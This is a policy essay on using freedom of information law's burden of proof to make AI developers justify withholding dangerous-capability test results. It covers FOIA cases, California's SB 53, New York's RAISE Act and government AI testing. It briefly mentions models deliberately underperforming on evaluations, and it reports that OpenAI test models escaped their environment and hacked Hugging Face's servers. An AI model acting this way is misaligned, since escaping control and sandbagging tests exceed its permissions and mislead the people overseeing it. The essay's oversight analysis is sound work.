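# Freedom of information law's burden of proof as a template for making AI developers justify withheld dangerous-capability test results

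## What freedom of information law requires of a body that refuses

Freedom of information (FOI) law gives people a right to records that public bodies hold, subject to exemptions, which are listed grounds for withholding all or part of a record. More than a hundred countries have such a law. Under the best-known ones, a body that refuses a request carries the burden of proof. It must show that an exemption applies or release the record. The person who asked does not have to explain why they want it.

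FOI law mostly does not apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they are private. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, and publish only some of the results. A legislature that wanted them to justify withholding the rest could copy the burden of proof from FOI law. How well that would work depends on details that public bodies, regulators and judges have argued over for decades, usually in disputes about more routine records.

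### A refusal in Oxford

Christopher Hogan asked Oxford City Council for the makes, models, body types, fleet numbers, registration marks and vehicle identification numbers (the serial number that a manufacturer gives each car) of the vehicles it ran and those it had sold. The council refused the whole request, arguing that criminals could use the identification numbers together with the other details to "clone" vehicles, passing off one car as another. Section 31 of the UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* exempts information whose release would be likely to harm the prevention or detection of crime.

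Hogan complained to the Information Commissioner, who runs the UK's FOI regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the ICO's *Oxford City Council* (2005), the Commissioner accepted the council's argument for withholding the identification numbers but rejected it for everything else. The Commissioner also upheld a complaint under section 17, which governs what a refusal must contain. The council narrowly won the appeal over the identification numbers in the Information Tribunal's *Christopher Martin Hogan and Oxford City Council v IC* (2006). It could therefore withhold only the identification numbers, the one item it could connect to a crime.

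### From the request to the review

Most FOI disputes go through the same stages, starting from a right of access. Under section 1 of the UK Act, anyone who requests information is entitled to be told whether the authority holds it and, if so, to receive it. Release is therefore the default, and the authority can refuse only on a ground listed in the Act. For many of those grounds, it must pass a harm test by showing that disclosure would damage, or would be likely to damage, the interest the exemption protects. Many also carry a public interest test, which weighs the reasons for disclosure against the reasons for withholding. If only some passages qualify for exemption, the authority removes those and publishes the rest, which is called partial release. The requester can then take the refusal to an independent reviewer. In the UK, this is the Commissioner, then a tribunal, then the higher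 courts.

US law sets out a similar procedure with fewer stages. An agency has 20 working days to decide on a request and give its reasons. It may rely on nine exemptions, but it must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If it still refuses, the requester can sue. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the withheld pages in private. In court, "the burden is on the agency to sustain its action", under section 552(a)(4)(B) as printed in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*.

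The UK Act contains no such sentence but has much the same effect. Under section 2, a qualified exemption defeats the right to information only where the public interest in secrecy "outweighs" the public interest in release. The tribunal in Hogan's case read this to mean that the authority must release the information if the two interests balance equally. The tribunal also noted that the Act contains no general presumption in favour of disclosure, so the rule for ties depends heavily on the word "outweighs".

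Other countries' statutes state who bears the burden of proof. In India, section 19(5) of the Right to Information Act 2005, reproduced in the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *Burden of Proof*, places it on the information officer in any appeal. The Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) explains that section 61 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act places it on the party claiming the exemption. In *Attorney General for the Commonwealth v Dreyfus* (2016), the Attorney-General had refused a request because it would take too much work. He could not meet the burden and lost his appeal in the Federal Court of Australia. In Canada, section 48 of the Access to Information Act places the burden in court on the government institution.

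### Foreseeable harm

Until 2016, a US agency could usually defend a refusal by showing that the record fell within an exemption. Congress thought agencies were overusing the exemptions, especially the one for internal deliberations, so it added a condition in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. An agency may now withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

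The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, insisted in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021) that the 2016 amendment must make a difference. News organisations had asked for records about FBI agents posing as journalists. The judges agreed that a draft report by the Justice Department's Inspector General fell within the exemption for deliberations, but the government still lost on that draft because it had not shown what harm would follow from releasing it. The FBI's main declaration dealt with harm in two paragraphs meant to cover every deliberative record in the case. The judges compared it with an FBI declaration from 2008 and found very little difference.

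The court required the agency to explain why releasing this type of material, in this setting, "would" impede its deliberations. Showing that it "could" was not enough. An agency may justify withholding by category if it shows the harm for each category separately. The judges pointed to an earlier case that the government had won, in which it had written pages of explanation for redactions in two records totaling four pages. They also let the FBI withhold emails in which its director, James Comey, and senior staff discussed how to answer a public attack on undercover tactics still in use, because the context made the harm obvious.

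Three years later the same court applied the rule to a document that resembles an outside audit of an AI developer. HSBC's deal with US prosecutors over money laundering required the bank to take on an independent monitor. The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, asked the Department of Justice for the monitor's 2015 report. The department withheld all of it under Exemption 8, which covers reports prepared for bank regulators and does not mention harm.

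Senior Circuit Judge Rogers (2024), in *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice*, asked first whether an exemption covered the record and then whether release would cause foreseeable harm. Even where an exemption covers an entire record, the agency must release any part that it can separate out without foreseeable harm. Another judge had already read the monitor's report in a closed inspection and concluded that the danger could be dealt with by redacting employees' identities, the processes that criminals could exploit, the names of countries and the material from foreign regulators. In its evidence, the department did not meaningfully explain why releasing the rest would do damage. It argued that a redacted report would lack context, and the court replied that Exemption 8 does not protect context. The court sent the case back without ordering release, so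 the department could still win with better evidence.

### The harm test

In UK law, the harm test is part of the wording of individual exemptions, which use the word "prejudice" to mean harm. *The prejudice test*, guidance for public authorities from the regulator, the ICO, sets out a three-step method taken from Hogan's case.

The authority must first name an interest at risk that the exemption protects. A department relying on the exemption for the UK's economic interests cannot justify refusal under that exemption by describing damage to British interests abroad that is not clearly economic.

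Next, the body must show that disclosing this particular information would cause damage that is real and more than trivial. Nobody can prove a future event, and the ICO does not require that. In a dispute over a list of empty properties in Bexley, the tribunal said that predicting harm was speculative and was willing to extrapolate from the evidence it had. But belief without evidence is not enough. Hammersmith and Fulham council withheld its detailed criteria for towing badly parked cars, arguing that drivers would study them and park wherever they risked only a fine. It had no evidence that any driver would do this. The tribunal thought that drivers could already guess their chances from what the council had published, and that full publication might even reduce illegal parking, so the exemption failed.

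Finally, the authority must show how likely the harm is. If it claims that disclosure "would" cause harm, it must show that harm is more probable than not. If it claims only that disclosure "would be likely to", it must show a real and significant risk, which can be below 50%. The ICO expects the authority to state in its refusal which claim it is making. The lower claim is easier to establish but carries less weight in the public interest balance. Oxford's evidence about cloned cars supported only the lower claim, which is part of why the case was close.

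Public bodies argue that the public would misunderstand the information often enough that the ICO gives the argument its own heading, and AI developers could easily make it too. The Food Standards Agency made this argument about a review of safe cooking times for burgers, predicting sensational headlines about the company concerned. The Commissioner answered that the agency could publish an explanation alongside the review. The ICO allows exceptions, for instance where the only person who could explain the record has left.

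The Upper Tribunal still uses this method. In *Ecotricity Group Limited v (1) The Information Commissioner* (2026), a dispute over requests about pig culling, Judge West considered the interest, the causal link, the likelihood and the balance of public interest.

### Exemptions without proof of harm

Some exemptions cover a whole class of records, and the authority only has to show that the record belongs to the class. Section 35 of the UK Act, for example, covers information that relates to the formulation of government policy, whether or not disclosure would cause harm. The US exemption for bank reports works the same way, but since 2016 agencies have also had to meet the foreseeable harm rule.

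Exemptions are also either absolute or qualified. If an absolute exemption applies, such as the UK's exemption for information about the security services (section 23), the dispute ends. If a qualified exemption applies, the public interest test follows, and a body that has proved harm can still lose. In Hogan's case the tribunal remarked that the interest in secrecy generally fades over time, which helps the requester, and that the decision on identification numbers might be different once they were easier to find online. The US statute has no general public interest test.

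The UK Supreme Court has recently made it somewhat easier for public authorities to justify a refusal. Brendan Montague, a journalist, had asked for papers from working groups on trade after Brexit, and the government withheld agendas and minutes on two grounds, international relations and policy formulation. The majority judgment, by Sales and Burrows (2025), in *Department for Business and Trade v The Information Commissioner*, allows an authority to add together the public interests behind several qualified exemptions, so two exemptions that would each fail alone can together justify withholding information. Only interests behind an exemption that applies count towards secrecy, whereas the considerations in favour of disclosure are not restricted in this way. Two of the five justices dissented. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Department for Business and Trade v The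 Information Commissioner* (2025), they saw a real risk that decision-makers would weigh the public interest broadly and stop weighing each exemption with care. A developer would very likely plead security and commercial harm together, so anyone who borrows the UK wording for an AI law will need to specify whether the interests behind different exemptions can be combined.

### Giving a reason, proving it, and proving safety

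A refusal notice is a written statement of what a body is withholding, on which ground and why. Section 17 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* requires the authority to name the exemption, explain why it applies unless that is obvious, give its reasons on the public interest and tell the requester how to complain. According to the Act's official notes, the authority has 20 working days to issue the notice. The notice may leave out an explanation that would itself reveal exempt information. A US agency must also name the people responsible for the refusal and, in most cases, estimate how much it is withholding. If the case goes to court, the agency commonly files an index that gives the ground and reason for withholding each passage.

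These are all duties to give reasons, and a body can meet them and still be wrong to refuse. Hartlepool Borough Council withheld papers from 2005 on the transfer of an airport to a property firm, on the ground that disclosure would harm commercial interests. The Local Government Lawyer's *Council fails in appeal over FOI request and commercial prejudice* reports that the council lost because, although its reason was clear, it offered no evidence of what the harm would be. A law that obliged AI developers to state reasons, but entitled nobody to test them, would produce only refusal notices, typically like the FBI's two paragraphs.

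People confuse this burden of proof with another one in AI policy. Children of Icarus' newsletter essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that companies should have to prove their models safe, much as drug companies must before selling a drug in the United States, and that outside auditors should not have to prove them dangerous. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, similarly argue that development should halt if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its safety tests.

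A company that failed to justify secrecy would have to publish a document but could keep selling its model, whereas one that failed to prove its model safe would have to keep it off the market. Justifying secrecy is also much easier than proving safety. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can yet justify many of the assumptions a proof of safety would rest on. To withhold a transcript under a UK-style harm test, a developer would need to show that releasing it poses a real and significant risk, which a lawyer and a biologist could often do together. Meeting one burden can also make the other harder to meet. The better a developer argues that its transcripts would help somebody build a weapon, the harder it becomes to maintain that the model gives no such help, unless the transcripts come from a version without safety training.

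### What a dangerous-capability test leaves on file

FOI disputes depend on particular passages, so the contents of a dangerous-capability test record matter. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, for example by helping to design a bioweapon. They then design proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity, and try to get the model to perform them as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Success triggers some action, such as holding back the release. Some tests measure how much the model improves human volunteers' work on a harmful task. To anticipate future models, evaluators also look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and rely on the gap between the two being large enough to stop in time.

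Each stage leaves something on file. Developers publish parts of it in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and in risk reports, which argue at greater length how much danger the company's models pose. Practice varies between companies and between subjects, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Part of the record | What it holds | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
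| Protocol | Version of the model, tools and number of attempts allowed, method of grading | A summary |
| Prompts | The tasks or questions themselves | Little in biology and chemistry; more where the test is already public |
| Transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did | Short excerpts, if any |
| Score | Share of tasks solved, or the gain to human users | Most headline figures |
| Threshold | The result at which the developer has said it will act | The general wording, sometimes a number |
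| Interpretation | The argument from the score to a conclusion about danger | The conclusion and an outline of the reasoning |

A score alone is hard to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators failed to draw it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Evaluators who want to know what a determined criminal could do with a model may need a version without safety training and permission to train it further. A reader who does not know whether they had these cannot judge the score. The test protocol and the interpretation of the results would settle this, but developers tend to publish them only in outline.

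Most of the danger in the record is in the transcripts. A transcript in which the model solves a step in making a toxin might help a would-be poisoner, whereas a percentage score would not. Under Judge Rogers's approach to the HSBC report, a developer would have to go through the file part by part, and could not withhold the protocol because the transcripts were dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart would have developers publish and justify their assumptions unless publication is unsafe, for instance because it would alert malicious actors to a new line of attack. In FOI terms, that is an exemption with a harm test, although they do not specify who would have to prove the harm.

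The developer normally holds the full records of tests it runs itself. An outside evaluator holds the records of its own tests, often under a contract that restricts what it may publish. When a government laboratory runs a classified test, the developer may see only a summary. Public bodies therefore hold some of these records, and FOI law already applies to those.

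## Requesting AI test results from governments

The US and UK governments both run laboratories that test frontier models, and anyone may use FOI law to ask for the results. But officials have grounds for refusing, because developers usually hand over unreleased models voluntarily and much of the testing concerns national security.

### The halt to publication in the United States

In the United States, the obvious body to ask is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI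 signed agreements in May 2026 that provide for evaluations before a model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it issued joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It later published critical assessments of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

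On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a classified process for benchmarking advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and CAISI was likely to continue testing internally. Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to ask Cairncross to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

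CAISI must still answer FOI requests for whatever it holds, because an instruction not to publish is not an exemption. The executive order is the bigger obstacle because it gives the benchmarking to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. As Budd noted, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Exemption 1 protects properly classified records, and a 1959 statute also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities without showing that disclosure would cause harm. A requester might conceivably get a result from CAISI, but would have almost no chance of getting one that the NSA had produced.

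### A lawsuit over the testing rules

The same order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' exclusive access to a new model. "Trusted partners" could then use it before the general public. Officials finished the framework by the start of August but shared it only with a few companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. One official conceded that the framework was unclassified but told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

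The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that secret rules violate the rule of law. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) conceded that officials might have good reason to withhold parts of the framework, but called for its standards, requirements and structure to be published.

On August 7 the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of government power, sent FOI requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. It also sought similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities.

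Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the rules of the testing, not the results. The rules ought to be easier to obtain. The complaint expressly says that it does not seek the classified benchmarks or the thresholds, and it does not name CAISI's parent, NIST, as a defendant.

The Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and sought a preliminary injunction, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks and that information about the review would become outdated just as quickly. Agencies seldom answer FOI requests that fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* gives an average of 171 days for a simple request to the Department of Education.

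The lawsuit produced a prompt answer. By mid-September the science office had released 132 pages, but they revealed almost nothing beyond the names of two officials involved, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On September 15 the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

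The refusal came in a letter of October 30, written for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The letter came with an index of withheld items, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice and privilege) |
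| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. No court had ruled on the exemptions when Bot Mutiny reported them on November 6.

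The government's claim over the draft order looks strongest, because the document is a draft and includes discussion with government lawyers. Withholding the framework looks harder to defend. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice given before a decision, and officials had finished the framework and shown it to outside companies, although the privilege for presidential communications can also cover final documents. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with agencies. The framework consists of seven pages of rules for reviewing models, which do not obviously fit that description.

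Exemption 1 covers only classified records, and an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Officials can classify a record after someone requests it, but the 2009 executive order on classification requires them to decide document by document, with a senior official taking part. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when.

The government also says it cannot separate even one passage for release. The D.C. Circuit refused to accept a similar claim about the much longer HSBC monitor's report without better evidence. Here the judge could read all 60 pages in an afternoon.

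### Results that companies volunteer

A request for actual test results would probably depend on Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information the government has obtained from others. The leading case on volunteered information concerns nuclear safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected frank reports about mishaps at their plants. It gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission keep them confidential. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports.

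Until then, an agency relying on Exemption 4 generally had to show that release would make such information harder to obtain in future or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit kept that test for information that companies must submit but adopted an easier one for information they volunteer. Volunteered information is confidential if the company would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. The agency must prove the custom, but not that publication would hurt anyone's business. The court allowed the commission to withhold the safety reports.

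The judges' reasoning applies readily to AI companies, which will stop volunteering information if they expect officials to publish it, and the government will then know less. The campaigners replied that agencies and industry could arrange for submissions to be voluntary just to keep them from the public. The majority answered that FOI law does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that maximizes disclosure. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented because the new test made confidentiality depend on the company's own habits and gave judges no independent way to check whether those habits were reasonable.

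Most developers publish headline scores for models they release, so a developer would struggle to claim that scores are a kind of information it customarily keeps private. It could truthfully claim this about full transcripts and biology prompts. The legal test also gives developers a reason for secrecy, because their claim to confidentiality would improve if they stopped publishing scores.

Government pressure does not necessarily make a submission compulsory. The D.C. Circuit held in *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA* (2001) that this depends on whether the agency had legal authority to demand the information, regardless of what the company believed. A developer might reasonably wonder how voluntary the new framework is after June 2026, when the export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models. But a programme with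 no statute behind it may still get the easier secrecy rule.

Later law has mostly extended that rule. Since the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision in 2019, companies no longer need to show competitive harm for compulsory submissions either. The foreseeable harm rule of 2016, however, makes withholding harder. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that, under that rule, an agency using Exemption 4 must show foreseeable harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. That decision does not bind the courts in Washington, where Protect Democracy has sued.

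A requester has a better argument when the government ran the test itself, because Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a person outside the government. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York held that details of emergency loans to banks fell outside the exemption because the Federal Reserve had generated those details by making the loans. A score that CAISI produces by running its own questions through a model looks similar, though a developer could argue that the transcripts consist largely of its product's output.

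The testing agreement might determine whether the results can be withheld. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The statute on those agreements lets a laboratory protect jointly produced results from disclosure for up to five years, longer than most models stay on the market, if the results would have been confidential had they come from the company. A request to CAISI should therefore ask for the testing agreement along with the results.

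### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* covers government departments, so a request for the institute's records goes to the department, and the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner as usual.

The department's strongest ground for withholding material that a developer supplied is section 41, which covers information obtained from someone else who could sue for breach of confidence if it were released. The exemption is absolute, although the courts will not enforce a confidence if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. The words "obtained from" limit the exemption, as in the United States. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), the Information Tribunal held that the council had not obtained its agreement with the airline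 Ryanair from Ryanair, because the two had made it together. It could also be argued that the institute's own scores and grading notes were not obtained from the developer.

The department would then have to rely on other exemptions. To use section 43, on commercial interests, it must pass both the harm test and the public interest test. Section 22A protects unfinished research that the researchers intend to publish, if early release would harm the work. Section 24 covers information that must stay secret to safeguard national security. It is also subject to the public interest test, but a minister can sign a certificate that settles that the exemption is needed, unless a tribunal overturns it.

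Section 23, the absolute exemption for the security services, is much harder to overcome. It covers any information that they supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to them. The institute works on cyber risks with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so files from joint tests could well be exempt. Several of these exemptions also let the department refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a record, in which case the requester would not learn whether the institute had tested the model.

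The government set up the institute in 2023 without any power to make developers submit their models. If a developer does not submit a model before release, the department can correctly answer a request by saying it holds no pre-release results, and the Act does not oblige it to obtain them. The institute can still test a model once it is on sale, as any customer could. It would owe the developer little or no confidentiality over those results, so they may be the easiest to obtain. But the public version's safety training can hide what the model is able to do.

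### Records that stay with the company

The American framework has a similar gap. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out lower-cost open models, which anyone can download. Its reviewers may therefore never produce results for them. Developers' own tests make up much of the evidence about a new model, but a government receives the results only if the developer chooses to send them or a law requires it to. Even compulsory reporting may not help a requester. California's frontier AI law, for example, exempts certain reports to the state from public-records requests.

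A government's right to see a developer's records does not bring them within FOI law. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors asked for the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The private researchers had kept the data, and the funding agency had the right to obtain them but never did. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. By the same reasoning, the public could not request a transcript that an official read on a developer's premises but did not copy. British law also covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf, but a developer keeps its test files for its own purposes.

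The fullest public account of dangerous AI behaviour in 2026 came voluntarily from OpenAI. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI published a 37-page report about six weeks later. As Protect Democracy told the court, OpenAI had also invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. If OpenAI had kept those transcripts to itself, nobody could have obtained them through an FOI request.

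## What AI disclosure rules require of a developer that withholds

FOI law does not cover test files that a developer keeps to itself, so the public depends on laws that make the developer publish. California has had such a law since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a similar Illinois law starts the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with it. The table compares the California, New York and EU rules on five points that tend to decide FOI disputes.

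| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish test results? | Summaries, by the day it releases a model | As in California | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| On which grounds may it withhold? | Trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As in California | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
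| Must it give reasons? | For redactions, as far as secrecy allows | As in California | No |
| Who checks the reasons? | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely, but a new state office can make rules | Nobody, but the EU's AI Office gets the full report |
| What follows from a bad reason? | Possibly a penalty of up to $1 million | Possibly up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Nothing specific; general fines under the Act |

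### California's redaction clause

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risk and respond to the results. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

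A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

The redaction clause applies to both documents. A developer may redact information when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted text for five years.

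Much of this resembles FOI law. The grounds for withholding form a closed list. The word "necessary" implies partial release, since redacting a harmless paragraph is hardly necessary. The description resembles a refusal notice, and the developer, like a British authority, may omit details that would reveal the withheld information. The developer keeps the unredacted text, so a reviewer would have it to inspect.

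But the Act appoints no reviewer, so a reader who doubts a redaction has nobody to appeal to. The developer does not have to file the unredacted report with any official. The Act also has no public interest test, so a genuine trade secret stays secret however much the public would gain from seeing it.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, by suing a large developer for a civil penalty. One ground for suing is failure to publish a "compliant document", and a report with unnecessary redactions should count as such a failure. The Attorney General could presumably subpoena the unredacted report. It is less clear who would bear the burden of proof on whether a redaction was necessary. A plaintiff normally has to prove its case, but the Attorney General could argue that redaction is an exception to a duty to publish and that whoever relies on an exception must show that it applies.

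The legislature did not assign a burden of proof in the redaction clause, though it did in another part of the same Act. If an employee who reported a danger sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the developer's action against them, the developer "shall have the burden of proof". It must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

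### Leaving out instead of blacking out

A bigger weakness is that developers must give reasons only for redactions. SB 53 requires summaries, which necessarily leave things out. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored below the company's threshold on a biology test. The protocol, prompts and transcripts were never in the published document, so the developer has not redacted them and does not have to explain why it left them out.

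FOI law avoids this problem because people request the record itself. An agency that sent a summary of the HSBC monitor's report would still have to justify withholding the report. SB 53 starts from a document that the developer writes, and sets no minimum level of detail for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

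A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise leaving a passage out rather than blacking it out, because a redaction needs a public explanation and invites questions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), already treats the two as alternatives. It lets the company redact or summarise its disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow for other reasons. SB 53 limits the permitted reasons for redactions but not for summaries.

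The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary can mislead by omission, so the prohibition would cover a developer that reported only the tests its model had passed and implied there were no others. A developer could still make an accurate statement that gave little detail, and the prohibition excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

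### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. It may use a powerful model internally for months before that. During this period, a large developer only has to send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

The public cannot obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, along with reports of critical safety incidents and employees' reports of danger. California's constitution required the legislature to justify this limit on public access, and the legislature's reason was that such reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety". Some surely will, but the exemption covers them all. In FOI terms, it protects a class of records without a harm test, so a requester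 has no right even to the harmless pages.

These gaps mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. Under the Act, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

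*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers publish redacted versions of the summaries they already send to the state, which would be a modest improvement. The paper concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but argues that the temptation is weak because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims prove incomplete or misleading. That seems right for claims that events can disprove, but it is less reassuring about withheld material, since outsiders may never learn what a redacted passage contained.

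### How the bill shrank

Earlier versions of SB 53 came closer to FOI law. The Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns, and several of them bear on withholding:

- They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed assessments of internal models from the public reports and made the summaries sent to the state confidential.
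- They excused false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The audits were probably the biggest loss. An auditor would have had reason to read the unredacted reports every year and could have noticed a redaction that protected only the company's reputation. Without audits, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and far less for the leading developers. A frontier developer with lower revenue must publish a basic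 report but faces no civil penalty if it fails to.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, views the law more favorably. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the basis for them while government bodies verify their claims. It also argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. On redactions, at least, the critics have the stronger case, because an official would first have to obtain a document that the Act lets the company keep.

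In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independently auditing the safety of AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Whether the system helps with withheld results depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

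### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than it is now. That version entitled the Attorney General to see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. An official would have needed both the protocol and the test records to judge a developer's claim that information should stay secret.

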